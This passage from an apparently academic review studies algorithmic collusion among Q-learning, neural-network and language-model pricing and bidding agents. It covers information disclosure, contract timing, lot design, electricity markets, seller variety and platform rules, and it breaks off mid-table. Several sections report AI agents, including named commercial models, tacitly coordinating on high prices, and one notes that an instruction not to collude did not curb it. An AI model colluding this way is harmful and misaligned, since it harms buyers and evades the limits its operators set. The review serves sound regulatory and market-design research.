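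Decarolis and colleagues conclude that the seller earns less when bidders have more information. That holds in most of these auctions, but the neural networks paid more than the Q-learners in the first two. With a single position, the format is an ordinary second-price auction, and the networks' bids raised revenue to the benchmark. This is consistent with Banchio and Mantegazza's argument for counterfactual feedback, although the networks and the Q-learners differ in other ways besides the information they receive.

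When an auction sells several positions, many different bids can win the same position at the same price, and the auction has many equilibria. The neural networks reached a Nash equilibrium in at least 94 percent of runs of every auction, but in the last four auctions those equilibria produced less revenue than the benchmark. So counterfactual feedback helped bidders find best responses to one another, but it didn't steer them towards the equilibria that bring the seller high revenue. Retaliation can't explain the low revenue, because these networks optimize only for the current round.

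The higher revenue an operator earned from poorly informed bidders didn't last. When basic Q-learners had ten times as many rounds to learn, revenue in the five-bidder auction fell from 98.06 to 92.10. Decarolis and colleagues suggest that Google benefits from giving search advertisers less data, but part of that benefit may disappear as the advertisers' programs get more practice.

### Information about demand

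Sellers also get information from intermediaries. RealPage, for example, collects rental data from landlords and recommends rents to them. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (Wang and Ye, 2026) tests whether telling Q-learning sellers about demand makes collusion easier. Two sellers offer an identical good, and the seller with the lower price serves the market. At a price of p, total demand is either 10 − p or 6 − p, with equal probability in each round. The sellers always see each other's last prices, and the treatments differ only in what an intermediary tells them about demand before they set new prices.

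A cartel that knows the level of demand charges 5 when demand is high and 3 when demand is low, for an average joint profit of 17. If it doesn't know, it charges 4 and earns an average of 16. But rational sellers who know that demand is high are more tempted to undercut, because there is more profit to take. In theory, disclosing demand therefore lowers the profits of impatient colluding sellers and raises those of patient ones.

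The Q-learners did the opposite. Full disclosure gave them higher profits than no disclosure at low discount factors and lower profits at high ones. The same reversal appeared in a market with differentiated goods, so the shape of demand doesn't explain it. One possible cause is the size of the table each program has to fill. With 11 prices and no information about demand, the table has 121 rows. Full disclosure quadruples that number, but the programs experiment on the same schedule, so they learn less about each row. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that spreading exploration over more prices weakened coordination, and something similar may happen here at high discount factors.

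Wang and Ye also tried a policy called upper censorship, in which the intermediary always reports high demand correctly but sometimes reports low demand as high. At every discount factor, some rate of misreporting gave the sellers more profit than full disclosure. An intermediary that works for the sellers would therefore not choose full disclosure.

The paper warns that American proposals to stop intermediaries from using competitors' private data could backfire. Its experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that hiding demand from patient Q-learners can raise their profits. The sellers could see rivals' prices throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the intermediary hid them.

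### Choosing what to disclose

The right disclosure policy depends on what participants will do with the information. Q-learners without memory need to know what their other actions would have earned, and sellers that estimate demand need their rivals' prices. Withholding either can leave prices high by accident. But seeing rivals' actions clearly can help programs that remember past play and value future profits keep prices high. Language-model agents also seem closer to human participants in this respect. Bichler and colleagues found that these agents priced more competitively when they saw summaries of their own results instead of raw histories that included the rival's prices.

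*The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) argues against banning all exchange of information between learning algorithms. It proposes that regulators separate the information an algorithm needs to optimise properly from information that predictably helps algorithms coordinate. In a market with many participants, a private menu is a reasonable way to apply this distinction, because it gives the payoffs of other actions without naming anyone or revealing every bid.

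In a market with two participants, the same menu exposes the rival's action. The operator could instead report what each alternative action would have earned on average over the last few hundred rounds. Learning would be slower, but simple learners could still update all their estimates at the same rate, and a single act of undercutting would be hard to spot in the average. None of these experiments tests whether programs with memory would find a way to collude using the averages.

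## Timing, lot size and the number of goods on sale

Competition authorities tell public buyers who fear a cartel to award large contracts, rarely and at irregular times. The OECD (2025), which advises governments on economic policy, adds that buyers should avoid offering contracts of identical value together or one after another, because firms can easily share them out. Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues explain in *Bidding Rings and the Design of Anti-Collusion Measures for Auctions and Procurements* that a regular stream of small contracts lets ring members take turns winning, settle their debts later and threaten to punish a cheat at the next sale. A member who cheats on a small contract also gains little compared with what it stands to lose.

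The vitamins cartel ran from the 1980s to the late 1990s. Many buyers held sealed-bid procurements, which should have tempted members to cheat, but the cartel benefited because each contract was tiny relative to the world market and the procurements recurred regularly. The cartel gave each firm a fixed share of global sales, monitored output, and corrected any excess at the end of the year.

### What a longer wait does to a cartel

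Ivaldi and colleagues multiply a profit that arrives T periods from now by δ^T, so a longer wait between contracts lowers the effective discount factor. The table applies the earlier condition, δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, at an annual interest rate of 5 percent.

| Time between contracts | Discount factor per contract | Largest cartel that can hold |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.999 | 1,066 firms |
| One year | 0.952 | 21 firms |
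| Five years | 0.784 | 4 firms |
| Ten years | 0.614 | 2 firms |

Moving from weekly to yearly contracts makes collusion much harder to sustain in theory, but few industries have more than 21 serious bidders, so longer gaps between contracts will rarely be enough to stop a small group of patient firms from colluding.

Size matters only in comparison with later contracts. If every contract becomes ten times as large, the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment both grow tenfold, and the threshold stays where it was. Now suppose two firms share yearly contracts worth π each, and the buyer offers a single contract worth k times as much. A firm that sticks to the agreement gets half of this contract and half of every later one. A cheat takes all of it and nothing afterwards. Cheating pays if

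kπ > kπ/2 + [δ/(1 − δ)] × π/2,

which simplifies to k > δ/(1 − δ), or 20 at this interest rate. Irregular timing works differently. It doesn't lower the discount factor if the average wait stays the same, but it makes turns harder to plan.

### Learners on a slow schedule

A learning agent's owner sets its discount factor. Frick calculates that a factor of 0.99 per half-hour, taken literally, implies a yearly factor of about 10⁻⁷⁷, which would make next year's profits practically worthless. People who use 0.99 do not intend to discount profits that steeply. If an auctioneer switched from half-hourly to yearly sales, the agent would still use 0.99 unless its owner changed it, so the longer wait for retaliation would not affect its calculations. Frick's own pricing programs maximise average profit and have no discount factor.

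Making every contract larger by the same factor doesn't change how a Q-learner ranks its actions either. Multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies every estimate by ten, provided the starting estimates are scaled to match.

A slow schedule deprives learners of experience. At one contract per year, the 50,000 rounds that Frick's programs needed would take 50,000 years. A firm would instead train its program in a simulation first, but the programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso audited mostly stopped coordinating when matched with partners from other training runs. Rare contracts may therefore work better against Q-learners than against people, for a reason unrelated to punishment. They offer much less protection against language-model agents, which can coordinate within a few rounds.

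Pricing software has many chances to learn in markets where prices change often. Frick cites a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, where prices change about once an hour. When two nearby competitors had adopted pricing algorithms, their average margins rose by almost a third over a couple of years. A station that adopted alone saw no significant change. Two years of hourly prices is about 17,500 rounds, far fewer than simulated Q-learners need.

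### Taking turns and the size of price steps

Most simulations have all sellers set prices at the same time. Klein (2021) instead had two Q-learning sellers take turns, each responding to the other's current price. They still learned to collude, according to the review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025). Another review, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), notes that the sellers' profits fell as the steps between allowed prices became finer, and that Q-learning treats each price as unrelated to its neighbours.

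Lopes de Moraes and De Losso later found the same weakness when they went from 15 allowed prices to 200. Arithmetic from Frick helps explain why. With 15 prices, the table has 3,375 entries, and visiting each one 20 times at random takes 67,500 rounds. With 200 prices, it has 8 million entries, which would take 160 million rounds. The sellers also need a long period of mostly deliberate play, because a rival that prices at random can't punish anyone, and so random rounds can't teach a seller to collude.

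The short list of allowed bids that the Federal Communications Commission used to prevent coded messages would therefore make coordination easier for Q-learners. However, allowing finer steps does not reliably prevent coordination. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learning firms keep prices high on any finite list of prices, and a minimum probability that they do. Frick's programs choose from a continuous range of prices and still end up charging more than the competitive benchmark.

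### When prices may change

Irregular timing affects simple learners in a way that the advice about cartels doesn't account for. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) simulates two Q-learning sellers that change their prices at random moments. Whenever one seller updates, the other updates at the same moment with probability q. They always move together at q = 1, as in most earlier studies, and almost never at q = 0.

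Sellers without memory colluded when q was high and priced roughly competitively when q was zero. Spontaneous coupling requires both sellers to return to the high price together. If they update separately, the first to return earns little because its rival is still charging the low price, so it lowers its price again. In one run with two prices, the researchers had the sellers update together 100,000 times and then separately. After the switch, the estimates for both prices fell, and the sellers charged the low price most of the time.

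How memory changes the result depends on what the seller remembers. Conjeaud and colleagues gave some sellers the rival's current price and others only the rival's average price since their own last update. Sellers that saw the current price had a very high collusion index even at q = 0. This fits Klein's result, since his sellers also took turns and saw each other's current price. Sellers that saw only the average needed a high q to collude, and at low values their index was barely above that of sellers pricing at random.

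The researchers also looked for punishment by comparing how the sellers and untrained programs reacted to forced price cuts. Sellers that saw current prices showed a consistent pattern of cuts followed by recovery. Given the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, that pattern alone is weak evidence of punishment, so the result for prices is better supported than the result for punishment.

Evidence from petrol regulation supports the simulations, but only loosely. Since 2001, Western Australia's FuelWatch scheme has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day. Conjeaud and colleagues describe an academic consensus that prices rose and that stations colluded tacitly. Germany also publishes petrol prices for consumers but lets stations change them at any time, and research there found more competition. However, the two countries differ in other ways, and the Australian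 evidence isn't specifically about learning programs.

An online marketplace that passes on sellers' price changes could stagger them at random times and show sellers average prices instead of current ones. The experiment supports using both measures together. If all sellers update at once, the average since the last update is the same as the rival's last price, so averaging hides nothing. Auctioneers can make less use of this remedy, because sealed bids all take effect at the same moment, even when sale dates are irregular.

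### Dividing several goods

When several goods are on sale, participants can each take some and leave the rest to their rivals. Mannesmann and T-Mobil did this in the German spectrum auction of 1999, taking five each of ten similar licences. The OECD warns buyers in concentrated markets against making the number of lots equal to the number of likely bidders or a multiple of it, especially if the lots have similar values.

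It also advises against limiting how many lots one bidder may win, because a limit can help firms divide the contracts among themselves. However, a limit can protect future competition where one firm might otherwise win every lot.

Banchio and Mantegazza simulated market division with two Q-learning advertisers. A search engine sells one advertising slot on each of three keywords: the two advertisers' brand names and a neutral term. An advertiser's ad gets a click 100 percent of the time on its own brand, 60 percent on the neutral term, and 20 percent on the rival's brand. A click is worth a random amount between 1 and 2. Each keyword has its own second-price auction with a reserve price of 1. The advertisers choose only which auctions to enter, and then bid what a click is worth to them. Entering all three is a dominant strategy, because a winner never pays more than the click is worth.

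In 18 of 50 runs, each program learned to stay out of the auction for its rival's brand. When both advertisers enter an auction, each earns an average of 1/6 multiplied by its click rate, so if both enter every auction, each earns (1 + 0.6 + 0.2)/6 = 0.3 per round. An advertiser alone on its own brand pays the reserve price of 1 for a click worth 1.5 on average, and earns 0.5. The neutral term adds 0.1, for a total of 0.6. The division of brands broke down whenever one program discovered that it could profit from bidding on the other's brand. Both programs later returned to the division because their estimates were outdated, as in spontaneous coupling.

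Banchio and Mantegazza call it collusion when the Q-learning advertisers in their simulation divide the market, each bidding only on its own brand name, but their figures imply that the search engine gains from this. If both advertisers bid on a brand name, the average price is 1.33 per click, but half the time the winner is the rival, whose ad few people click. The average click rate is 0.6, so the search engine collects 0.80. If only the brand's owner bids, the search engine collects 1. If both advertisers' ads were always clicked, dividing the market would instead cut revenue from each brand name from 1.33 to 1.

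An operator that wanted to stop the programs from dividing the three keywords among themselves could tell each program what it would have paid in the auctions it skipped. If only the programs that entered an auction receive feedback, those that stayed out keep their outdated estimates. The operator could also sell the three keywords as a package, which would leave nothing to divide, but every brand search would then show the same company's ad.

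Language-model agents could divide a market more directly. Their training covers market division, and with a message channel they could assign lots as easily as Anthropic's agents agreed on price floors. Without messages, it may be harder for copies of one model to divide goods than to match a price, because they tend to make the same choice and dividing goods requires different ones. A brand name or home region in the prompt, or a record of who won which lot, could be enough to make their choices differ.

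### Uniform prices and pay-as-bid

Electricity markets sell many units at once, and the same few producers bid in them repeatedly. The grid operator ranks bids by price and accepts the cheapest until it has met demand. Accepted producers all receive the highest accepted bid under uniform pricing, which dominates in the United States and Europe, while each receives its own bid under pay-as-bid pricing.

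An example adapted from *Rethinking Pricing in Energy Markets* (Caragiannis, Jiang and Skoulakis, 2025) shows how uniform pricing and pay-as-bid differ. The operator needs 12 units. Four producers can supply 4, 6, 3 and 8 units, at costs of 0, 1, 2 and 3 per unit. If all of them bid their costs, the operator buys 4, 6 and 2 units from the first three. It pays 24 under uniform pricing and 10 under pay-as-bid.

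Producers have no reason to bid their costs under pay-as-bid, though. The European Commission argues that they would bid the price at which they expect the market to clear, so buyers would save nothing. A panel of economists advising California's power exchange around 2000 also concluded that switching to pay-as-bid wouldn't lower prices. Both are predictions about how human bidders would adapt. Producers can also gain by bidding above cost under uniform pricing. The producer with a cost of 2 can bid just under 3, still sell its two units, and raise the price of all twelve.

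Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the most expensive one-shot equilibrium under pay-as-bid never costs more than the most expensive one under uniform pricing, and costs less in a large family of markets. But neither rule is cheaper in every equilibrium. They then simulated producers using Hedge, a no-regret algorithm that shifts towards bids that would have earned more. In one market, four producers with no costs could each supply 30 percent of demand, and bids were capped at 800.

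Any three of these producers can cover only 90 percent of demand, so the operator always needs the fourth to supply the other 10 percent. Under uniform pricing, the price soon reached the maximum of 800. One producer bids 800 and sells that 10 percent. The others can bid anything lower and still sell all they have at 800, so they gain nothing by undercutting.

Under pay-as-bid, a producer that wants a high price has to bid high itself and risks selling only 10 percent. The producers therefore undercut one another until the price reaches about 267, where selling 30 percent earns no more than selling 10 percent at 800. One producer then raises its bid back to 800, the others follow, and the cycle repeats. The average price was significantly lower than under uniform pricing. Caragiannis and colleagues cite two studies of Q-learning bidders that also found higher prices under uniform pricing.

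These results seem to conflict with Banchio and Skrzypacz's auctions, in which Q-learners colluded when winners paid their own bids. But uniform pricing here does not extend the second-price auction to many units, because the price is set by an accepted bid rather than a losing one, and the accepted bid's owner profits from raising it. The high uniform price is also an equilibrium of a single round, so it reflects market power that the producers would have without colluding. Pay-as-bid helps in this example by lowering the competitive benchmark.

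### Congested power grids

Market power and collusion are hard to tell apart in electricity markets because a congested power line can shelter a producer from competition. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, used deep reinforcement learning to train four generators on a seven-node network where prices can differ between nodes. Each generator observed its own output and profit and the price at every node, but not the others' bids. They created 18 environments by varying demand, differences in cost, and whether the lines had capacity limits.

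Markups over the price with honest bids were generally modest without line limits and substantially higher with them. Among the markets with line limits, markups were higher when demand was high and when the generators had similar costs. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then applied three tests to three of these markets, which they chose because bids were stable and below their upper limit, and a generator could gain by deviating.

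- They forced one generator to maximise its immediate profit. In both low-demand markets, rivals cut their bids, which hurt the deviator, and later raised them again. In the medium-demand market they didn't react in this way.
- They retrained the generators with little memory and almost no weight on the future. Bids didn't consistently fall, but the reactions to a deviation disappeared.
- They replaced the learned strategies with repeated best responses. In the low-demand markets, deviating paid at first, but profits then generally fell below their original level. The medium-demand market showed no such pattern.

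Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that the low-demand markets are consistent with tacit collusion, partly supported by market power, and that market power alone better explains the medium-demand market. The case for collusion is weaker than the agreement between the three tests suggests. A generator that simply responds to market conditions might also lower its bid when a rival does. Removing its memory would stop that response just as it would stop a punishment, so the second test can't distinguish the two. The third test shows that the generators earned more than they would by competing, but not that they held back because they foresaw the consequences. During training, part of each generator's learning algorithm could also use joint market information, which independent firms would not normally share.

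Bids stayed high even when the generators cared almost only about immediate profit. Slower punishment would therefore do little to lower such bids. Markups were much smaller in the simulations without line limits, so adding transmission capacity looks more promising than changing the auction schedule.

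## The number and variety of participants

New power lines can lower prices by letting more producers compete for the same customers. In theory, any extra competitor makes collusion harder, because sellers can sustain it only if their discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which rises with the number of sellers n. Experiments with people mostly support this. With learning agents, the effect depends more on which agents join than on how many there are.

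### Groups of people

In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) ran laboratory markets in which participants chose how much to produce. They found some collusion with two firms, output at about the competitive benchmark with three, and no collusion with four or five. Longer play doesn't change this pattern much. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 rounds, two-firm markets gradually became collusive, but no four-firm market did so permanently.

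In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) had groups of two, four, six and eight students set prices for identical goods, with and without a minute of online chat before each round. After round 20, each round had a 5/6 chance of being followed by another. This probability serves as the discount factor, and in theory it allows groups of up to six to sustain a high price, but not groups of eight. Chat raised profits in groups of every size, including eight, and medium-sized groups gained the most. Groups of four that started with chat kept colluding after the researchers switched it off.

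*Why factors facilitating collusion may not predict cartel occurrence* reports a similar experiment in which firms chose quantities instead of prices. The number of firms made no significant difference once they could talk to each other. A large group therefore protects an operator against tacit collusion among people, but much less when those people can communicate.

### An extra bidder or a reserve price

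Auctioneers can also set a reserve price, but Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions versus Negotiations*, show that one more bidder is usually worth more. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An ascending auction brings in about 0.42 on average with two bidders and the best reserve price, 0.5, but 0.50 with three bidders and no reserve. Under reasonable assumptions, their theorem extends this result to any number of bidders and to any other way of negotiating with the smaller group. *Does a Seller Really Want Another Bidder?* objects that the model doesn't explain how the seller attracts the extra bidder.

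The comparison also assumes that the bidders compete. If all three collude and there is no reserve, they pay nothing. If two bidders collude and face a reserve of 0.5, they pay it whenever at least one of them values the object that highly, which happens three quarters of the time, so the seller still averages 0.375. The reserve price therefore protects the seller better than an extra bidder does when a ring might include everyone.

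### Q-learning bidders

Banchio and Skrzypacz added a third Q-learning bidder to their first-price auctions. This made low bids harder to sustain at their usual discount factor of 0.99, but low bids returned when the discount factor was 0.999. In Rawat's simulations, adding bidders raised revenue with every kind of bidding software tested.

The threshold for three rational bidders is about two thirds, so it can't explain a difference between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999, but the speed of learning might. When a program keeps making the same bid, each auction closes a fraction α(1 − δ) of the gap between its estimate for that bid and the long-run value, where α is the learning rate and δ is the discount factor. With α at 0.05, the gap halves in about 1,400 auctions when δ is 0.99 and in about 14,000 when δ is 0.999. In the standard settings, the exploration rate halves about every 3,500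 auctions, so at 0.999 the programs largely stop exploring before their estimates settle. Banchio and Skrzypacz didn't test this explanation.

They also tried a reserve price of 0.2 with two bidders. The bids looked much like the original ones with everything below 0.2 cut off. The reserve guaranteed the seller a minimum but did little to restore competition above it. It may even help the programs coordinate on the lowest valid bid, because bidding below the reserve amounts to staying out, and the option to stay out had this effect in the earlier simulations.

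In another variation, the two programs faced a fringe, represented by an extra bid drawn at random between 0 and 1 in every auction. If both programs bid b, they beat the fringe with probability b and together earn b(1 − b) on average, which is highest at 0.5. Most of their bids were higher, at 0.60 or 0.65. At 0.60 they jointly earn 0.24, against a maximum of 0.25 and a competitive benchmark of about 0.05, which gives a collusion index of about 0.95. This seems to contradict Banchio and Skrzypacz's conclusion that the fringe significantly reduced the gains from collusion.

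The seller still earns much more with the fringe. At a common bid of 0.60, average revenue is 0.68, compared with 0.24 when the two programs bid alone. Much of this comes from the fringe's own winning bids, and the rest from the higher bids the programs need to beat it. An outside bidder can therefore raise the seller's revenue even when the others collude almost as much as before.

### More language-model sellers

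In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) put language-model agents into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. The agents ran on an open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1. Their prompt contained an instruction to maximise discounted profit, with a discount factor of 0.95, and up to 100 rounds of past prices. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

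The researchers report that prices were 22 percent above the competitive benchmark with two sellers, 36 percent with three, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. But they measure every market against 1.47, the benchmark for two sellers, and the benchmark falls as sellers join. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) calculates a benchmark of 1.33 for four sellers with the same demand and costs. The table compares each price with the right benchmark for its market. Its last column shows how far the price had moved from the benchmark towards the monopoly price.

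| Sellers | Average price | Benchmark | Monopoly price | Price above benchmark | Share of the way to monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% | 26% |

Buyers fared worse with three sellers than with two, because the three agents settled on exactly the monopoly price. Collusion weakened with four and five sellers but didn't disappear. The price reported for five sellers is the lowest in the final round, so the average price was higher.

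Keppo and colleagues also conclude that larger groups take longer to coordinate. Some of that delay comes from their test, which requires every pair of prices to stay within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds. This is harder to meet with ten pairs than with one. They note that Calvano and colleagues also found collusion among Q-learning sellers to be robust to changes in the number of firms. The rule that four competitors are enough to prevent collusion holds well for people who can't talk, but it is not safe to rely on for either kind of agent.

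### Outsiders in a colluding market

Real markets often mix sellers that use pricing agents with sellers that don't. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) models what happens when one of N sellers stops using its agent and sets prices by hand. It uses the market from the model by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, where the cheapest seller serves everyone at a price between 0 and 1. The agents' strategies form an equilibrium of the repeated game, so no seller gains by changing only its own strategy. The seller without an agent follows a no-regret strategy, which represents a person using simple trial and error.

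Suppose all N sellers charge 1, each earns 1/N, and they threaten to charge 1/N permanently if anyone charges less. A seller that undercuts earns almost 1 once and no more than about 1/N per round afterwards, so it gains almost nothing over a long game. An outsider that follows a no-regret strategy undercuts anyway. The others then carry out their threat, and the outsider learns to charge just under 1/N. With ten sellers, the price falls from 1 to about 0.1.

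Cleverer threats can keep the price higher, but only up to a limit. The argument is simplest if the seller with the lowest profit becomes the outsider.

1. The price is never above 1, so the sellers' profits add up to at most 1 and the lowest earner gets at most 1/N.
2. Since the agents were in equilibrium, this seller can't earn noticeably more than 1/N by switching to a no-regret strategy.
3. A no-regret seller does about as well as the best fixed price would have done. No fixed price p can therefore have earned more than 1/N, so the other sellers' lowest price was above p in at most a fraction 1/(Np) of rounds.
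4. Adding up over all values of p, the average market price is at most (1 + ln N)/N.

This limit is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.60 with four and 0.33 with ten. Collina and colleagues show that some threats reach it. A limit of the same form, up to a constant factor, applies if the outsider earned no more than the median seller. One outsider therefore restrains collusion a lot in a large market but very little in a small one, where collusion is most likely.

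The result fails if the seller with the highest profit leaves, because the remaining agents may have aimed their threats at each other. It also fails if the agents notice the outsider and adapt to it. The price can then stay close to 1 no matter how many sellers there are. Language-model agents reread the market history every round, so they seem more likely to adapt this way than programs with frozen tables.

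The equilibrium assumption is also doubtful for Q-learning sellers. In the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, nearly all pairs included a seller that could have earned more with a different plan. Collina and colleagues make only the weaker assumption that no seller would gain by switching to a no-regret strategy, but the audit didn't test that.

In the model, if M outsiders (two or more) follow no-regret strategies, the long-run average price is at most M/e^(M−1), whatever the other sellers do. This bound is 0.74 for two outsiders, 0.41 for three, 0.20 for four and 0.09 for five.

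Laboratory markets that mix people and algorithms give the model some support. Collina and colleagues cite two studies, by Normann and Sternberg and by Werner, in which prices rose as more sellers used algorithms. In a third, by Schauer and Schnurr, mixed markets could have lower prices than markets with only people, because people and algorithms had trouble coordinating.

### Agents with different settings

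Keppo and colleagues paired language-model agents that differed in one respect at a time. An impatient agent had a discount factor of zero in its prompt, and a low-data agent couldn't see its rival's past prices. The researchers repeated some tests with GPT-5-mini, five runs each, then again with an instruction not to collude. The table shows average prices and how far they were from the two-seller benchmark of 1.47.

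| Pair | DeepSeek-based agents | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini told not to collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 (+22%) | 2.31 (+57%) | 1.04 (−29%) |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 (+10%) | 2.00 (+36%) | 1.05 (−28%) |
| Both impatient | 1.47 (0%) | 1.05 (−29%) | 1.03 (−30%) |
| One low-data | 1.58 (+7%) | 2.09 (+42%) | 1.44 (−2%) |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between agents make collusion fragile. Their patience results can be explained more simply by impatience itself, with no added effect from the difference between agents. Among the DeepSeek-based agents, when one was patient and the other impatient, the price was about halfway between the higher price set by two patient agents and the lower price set by two impatient ones. The test of data access has no condition in which both agents lack their rival's prices, so it can't separate the effect of unequal information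 from that of less information. Bichler and colleagues found that hiding rivals' prices from every agent also lowers prices.

The impatience result also qualifies an earlier finding by Fish and colleagues, who told GPT-4 agents that earlier profit is always preferable and saw almost no effect on prices. The instruction here, to value only immediate profit, was much stronger, and the agents followed it.

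With GPT-5-mini, both kinds of mixed pair charged less than the matched patient pair but still more than the monopoly price of 1.92. These results are less encouraging for buyers than the idea that collusion is fragile suggests.

Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version barely changed the average price, which was 1.78, but coordination took 458 rounds instead of 195. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the smaller model settled at a price of about 1.80, while the larger one charged 1.75 and sold more.

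The lowest price in the final round fell further when a language-model agent faced a Q-learning seller, to 2 percent above the benchmark if the Q-table was frozen and 8 percent if it was still being updated. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of program can't read each other's signals. But the Q-learning seller had trained with another Q-learner, and such sellers mostly stop coordinating when paired with any new partner. The experiment's thousand rounds were also far too few for a Q-learner to learn a new arrangement, so the results don't show that a lasting mix of the two would stay competitive.

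The instruction not to collude led patient GPT-5-mini agents to cut their prices almost to the unit cost of 1. At that level they earn about a tenth of what they would earn by simply competing, so a firm would have good reason to delete the instruction. Such an instruction may also fail to prevent collusion in other settings. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which sellers, some of them also based on GPT-5 Mini, chose quantities in two markets, and a ban written into the prompt didn't reduce collusion.

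### Agents from different developers

Firms that buy pricing software from different vendors may end up with different underlying models. Lee tested this with four sellers and the cheapest models from four developers, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. The agents couldn't communicate, and each market ran 20 times for 200 rounds. The last column of the table shows buyers' surplus, scaled to 1 at the competitive benchmark and 0 at the monopoly price.

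| Sellers | Average price | Collusion index | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
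| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 0.85 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 0.91 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

The collusion index is misleading for the four GPT sellers. It is negative because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, which is bad for both sellers and customers.

Mixing models in a market had no consistent effect. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, and the difference was not significant. Adding Gemini to a market tended to raise prices. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, and prices then fell for about 30 rounds. After that, both models nearly stopped reacting. When a rival newly undercut them, Gemini agents lowered their price in the next round only 22 percent of the time and Claude agents 18 percent. Markets that start with higher prices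 therefore tend to settle at higher prices. No effect in the two-model markets remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, so the pattern across markets is more informative than any single effect.

The best evidence that variety discourages collusion is the market with one seller of each model, which came close to competition. However, this was the only market with more than two models, and it included a GPT agent. Markets with GPT rarely settled (11 of 100 runs, compared with 102 of 120 without it), and two of the three other GPT mixtures also left buyers with most of their surplus. One erratic seller could therefore explain the result as well as variety does. Testing a market with three of the models but no GPT would help separate these explanations.

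In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, Gemini kept prices high but DeepSeek profited more. Gemini charged 1.85 and DeepSeek 1.79, and that six-cent difference gave the DeepSeek sellers a collusion index of 0.87 and the Gemini sellers 0.59. Lee compares this to price leadership, in which one firm holds a high price and its rivals sell more by charging slightly less. An investigator who looks for the firm with the largest gain would therefore find a follower instead of the leader.

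Leading can still be worthwhile. The Gemini sellers earned 0.59, well above the 0.24 that sellers earned in the all-DeepSeek market, so a firm that noticed its rivals undercutting it might reasonably keep its software.

### Choosing whom to add

An operator who wants to use variety to reduce collusion needs to know how the chosen agents price together. In Lee's experiment, replacing two of four Claude sellers with DeepSeek lowered the average price from 1.91 to 1.56, while replacing them with Gemini raised it to 2.08, even though both changes made the market equally diverse. These effects will also change as developers release new models, so a mix that lowers prices this year may not do so next year.

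Adding sellers that keep competing whatever the others do is more dependable. A platform could run a few no-regret sellers itself or give small firms free no-regret pricing software. In Collina and colleagues' model, five no-regret sellers hold the average price below a tenth of the maximum, however many colluding agents they face. An operator could also bring in newcomers at random times, or replace one agent in a pair that has learned to coordinate.

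This remedy works only if the added sellers have enough capacity, because the limit on the price assumes that the cheapest seller can serve the whole market. In the electricity example, where the grid operator needed all four producers, a small competitor that always undercut them would sell out. The others could still charge the maximum price if buyers needed all of them to meet the remaining demand.

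## Rules that make coordination unprofitable

An operator that can't find dependable competitors can instead change what its existing participants earn. Online marketplaces are well placed to do this because they decide which sellers a customer sees. If a marketplace sends extra customers to any seller that cuts its price, undercutting may be more profitable than keeping prices high. An auctioneer can similarly set payments so that bidders gain nothing by colluding.

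### Showing only the cheapest sellers

Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, study price-directed prominence, a rule under which the platform shows customers only the k cheapest of n sellers in each round. The goods differ, as in the market that Calvano and colleagues used, so some customers don't see the product they would have liked best.

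When sellers compete, the rule pushes prices down to cost, because a hidden seller sells nothing and can get back on display by undercutting slightly. Customers gain only if the lower prices outweigh the lost variety. In this demand model, consumer surplus (what customers gain from buying, after paying the price) grows with the sum of e^((a − p)/μ) over the sellers on display, where p is a seller's price, a is the quality of its product and μ measures how much the products differ.

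Without the rule, each of the n sellers charges more than μ above cost, so its term in the sum is less than 1/e of what it would be at cost. With the rule, k sellers charge exactly cost. Customers therefore gain whenever k is greater than n/e, so a platform could hide up to about 63 percent of the products and still help them. But with four or more sellers, showing only one always leaves customers worse off.

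If the sellers fully collude, customers lose no matter how many sellers the platform hides. The table applies the model's formulas to two sellers with a unit cost of 1 and the same demand as in Calvano and colleagues' market.

| | Price, both shown | Consumer surplus | Price, cheaper one shown | Consumer surplus |
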